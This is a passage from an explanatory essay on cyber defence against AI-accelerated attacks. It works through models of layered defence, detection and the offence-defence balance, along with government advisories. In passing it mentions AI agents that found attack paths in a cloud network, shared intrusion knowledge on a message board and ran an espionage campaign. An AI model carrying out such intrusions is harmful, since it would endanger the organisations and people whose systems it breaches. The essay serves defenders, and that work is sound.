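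Detection improves hardening in return. An alarm can reveal a path that the attack graph left out, and the company can then close it to later intruders. The logs used for detection also show which permissions nobody uses.

### Dividing a budget

*Defense in Depth* (Lohn, 2019), a paper from the research organisation RAND, compares two ways of using several layers of defence. In a blockade, the defender hopes that at least one layer will hold. In a delay strategy, the defender expects every layer to fail eventually and tries to find and expel the intruder before the last one fails.

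In the model of delay, an intruder who hides all traces of earlier steps gets through n layers unnoticed with probability e^(−λτn), where λ is the rate at which the defender discovers intruders and τ is the time the intruder needs to get through one layer. This probability depends only on the product λτn, so doubling the rate of discovery has the same effect as doubling the number of layers.

Suppose a unit of money buys either one unit of detection or one more layer. A company that splits ten units equally gets a product of 5 × 5 = 25, while one that spends nine on detection and one on layers gets 9 × 1 = 9. Lohn therefore advises increasing all three quantities together. But the equal split depends on equal prices, and the model includes no measured prices. If detection is cheap and another layer would take years to build, the company should buy more detection.

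In the race model, a fast step is as likely to raise an alarm as a slow one, but the response may come too late. In Lohn's model, discovery ends the attack at once, but a fast intruder leaves less time for discovery. If the defender has a 20 per cent chance of discovering the intruder during each five-minute step, the defender catches a four-step intruder 59 per cent of the time. At ten seconds per step, that falls to 3 per cent. The race model fits software that checks every log entry and Lohn's fits analysts who search for intruders by hand, but both support using automation against fast attackers.

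Lohn also asks whether a blockade should consist of a few strong defences or many weak ones. In the model, a defence costs more the less often it fails. Suppose halving the failure rate doubles the price, and the defences fail independently. For the same money, a company could have:

| Defences | Failure rate of each | Chance that all of them fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 10% | 1% |
| 8 | 40% | 0.07% |
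| 16 | 80% | 2.8% |

Eight mediocre defences do best here, but much of their advantage disappears if they tend to fail together. If one failure makes each of the other defences 1.5 times as likely to fail, the chance that all eight fail rises from 0.07 to about 1.1 per cent. For the two stronger defences, it rises only from 1 to 1.5 per cent.

Some measures need no such calculation. Lohn notes that a company should simply buy any defence that is both cheap and effective. Removing a forgotten permission is usually both, so it comes before deciding how to divide the rest of the budget.

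### Many attackers at once

AI may also multiply the number of attackers. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2025) models attackers who learn from failure. Each attacker needs repeated attempts to break a defence, which then stays broken for that attacker, and risks discovery each time. With 15 defences that take about 20 attempts each, a 5 per cent chance of discovery per attempt and 100,000 attackers, the chance that anyone gets through them all is just under 5 per cent. Doubling any one of the number of defences, the attempts each requires or the chance of discovery cuts this to roughly one in 100 million.

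The result is just as sensitive in the other direction. Halving the chance of discovery per attempt from 5 to 2.5 per cent makes it almost certain that at least one of the 100,000 attackers gets through. Fifteen successive defences is also a lot, since the path that AISI's models found in its own cloud had five steps. With five defences and the other figures unchanged, there is about a 54 per cent chance that at least one of just 100 attackers succeeds.

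The model also assumes that attackers don't share what they learn, but OpenAI's agents did, on a message board. On the other hand, it leaves out the benefit to the defender when repairs made after one attack also stop other attackers.

Lohn sounded more worried in December 2025, after Anthropic had disclosed the AI-run espionage campaign. CSET's *Anthropic's AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025) summarises an op-ed in which Lohn warned that layered defence was breaking down against adaptive attackers at large scale. This warning is compatible with the model, because a monitored system with enough layers can hold against huge numbers of attackers, but many companies have few layers and weak monitoring.

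### Does more investment favour attack or defence?

Security scholars call the relative ease of attacking and defending the offence-defence balance. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask how it changes when both sides invest more. They compare the problem to walling a border. A wall along half the border provides much less than half the protection of a complete one, because attackers can go through the gap.

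Their model of cyberattacks concerns unknown software flaws, but it also fits attack paths. Suppose a system has N paths, the attacker finds A of them, and the defender finds and closes D, each at random. On average, the attacker is left with A × (N − D)/N usable paths. With 20 paths, that is 1.8 if each side finds two, 5 if each finds ten, 1.8 again if each finds 18, and none if both find all 20. When both sides invest more at the same rate, the attacker therefore benefits at first and the defender later.

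However, an intruder needs only one path. If each side finds 19 of the 20 paths at random, there is still a 95 per cent chance that the attacker has found the one the defender missed. By this measure, the balance shifts towards the defender only when the search is almost complete.

Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that defenders do better if both sides tend to find the same paths, and suggest that highly optimised tools might produce more of this overlap than human searchers do. If Pellow and an intruder run the same AI model and it finds the same 19 paths for both, the intruder has none left once Pellow has closed them. This is a good reason for defenders to search with models at least as capable as those attackers use. But Garfinkel and Dafoe's model treats finding a flaw as equivalent to fixing it and assumes that no new flaws appear, whereas real companies often leave known flaws unfixed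 and introduce new ones. It also leaves out detection, so it can't be used to judge whether the next pound is better spent on hardening or on faster response.

CSET's *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists 44 expected effects and finds the field too varied for a single answer on whether AI favors attackers or defenders. In the shorter policy brief, Lohn thinks defenders could gain more than attackers because they can impose delays, but only if AI does defensive work reliably and defenders keep up with newly discovered flaws. Attackers can usually tolerate a failed attempt, while a defender's faulty configuration change or automatic response can cause the outage it was meant to prevent. Lohn therefore recommends keeping a manual way to run critical systems.

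The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, is more pessimistic in *Tipping the Scales* (2025). It acknowledges that AI has traditionally helped defenders but warns that newer models may help attackers more, partly because the most capable ones are increasingly expensive to run. Cost seems less of a problem for finding attack paths, since AISI's models found a serious one for less than £150.

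An article in Lawfare argues instead that automation makes the least difference when state-backed attackers target large, well-resourced organisations. These organisations have more data, which tends to improve the AI models that defend them. But the article's evidence ends in early 2025, before agents could take over a whole test network. Large organisations also have more paths to close, so the extra data probably helps their detection more than their hardening.

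### What official bodies put first

Government agencies mostly recommend hardening first, while telling organisations to prepare for its failure. In June 2026, the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026), from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, issued a joint statement that calls layered defence "essential" and warns that breaches will occur. The first action it recommends is limiting unnecessary access and outside connections. Inside Privacy's *Five Eyes Cybersecurity Agencies Issue Statement Regarding AI-Related Shifts in Cybersecurity Risks* lists the others as faster patching, dealing with unsupported systems, stronger identity and access controls, and preparing for incidents. techpartner.news' *Five Eyes security alliance issues warning on AI risks* reports that, when preparing for incidents, organisations are advised to "focus on fast containment and recovery".

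This order makes sense because removing access protects against intruders of any speed, and fast containment matters for the paths that remain. But a company that finishes each action before starting the next could spend years on the first four and never automate its response.

*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports on a November blog post that an incident handler at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped write. According to the post, AI-assisted attacks have risen markedly since September, but none of the weaknesses they exploit is new. The NCSC says established practices still work, but organisations that neglect them have less room for error.

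Advice differs more on when to segment. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists least privilege among its immediate measures, along with patching and multi-factor authentication. Its longer-term measures include segmentation, monitoring likely attack paths and responding to stolen credentials within minutes. Postponing segmentation may be realistic, since it can take years, whereas a permission can be removed in moments. But postponing fast response is harder to justify when attackers already move quickly.

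Mogull treats boundaries as more urgent. In the first phase of Mogull's plan, defenders update exposed network equipment and protect its management pages. In the second, which they start without waiting to finish the first, they isolate the most important applications. Mogull wants boundaries in series because each one adds a step to the intruder's path, whereas boundaries in parallel only let the intruder choose which to attack. Mogull wants to slow intruders mainly to gain time for patching, but the delay also gives a security team time to remove them.

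In *AI-accelerated attacks demand mitigation now, patching later* (Stevens, 2026), the head of Miggo Security advises companies that can't patch a flaw within an hour to block attacks on it another way and patch later. Miggo sells a product for this. Blocking attacks this way makes sense for a known flaw, but it wouldn't stop an intruder who uses a valid credential and permissions the company has granted.

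Eddy (2026) reports in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* that CISA called for faster containment, tighter access controls and advance authorisation after intrusions across government and critical infrastructure. Advance authorisation presumably means deciding before an attack which emergency actions responders may take. If nine of Pellow's ten minutes are spent finding someone to approve a cut-off, approval in advance reduces the response to one minute. In the race, that raises the chance of stopping the ten-second agent from zero to 36 per cent on an eight-step path. On a four-step path, the agent still finishes first, so Pellow would have to automate the response, add a delay or remove the path.
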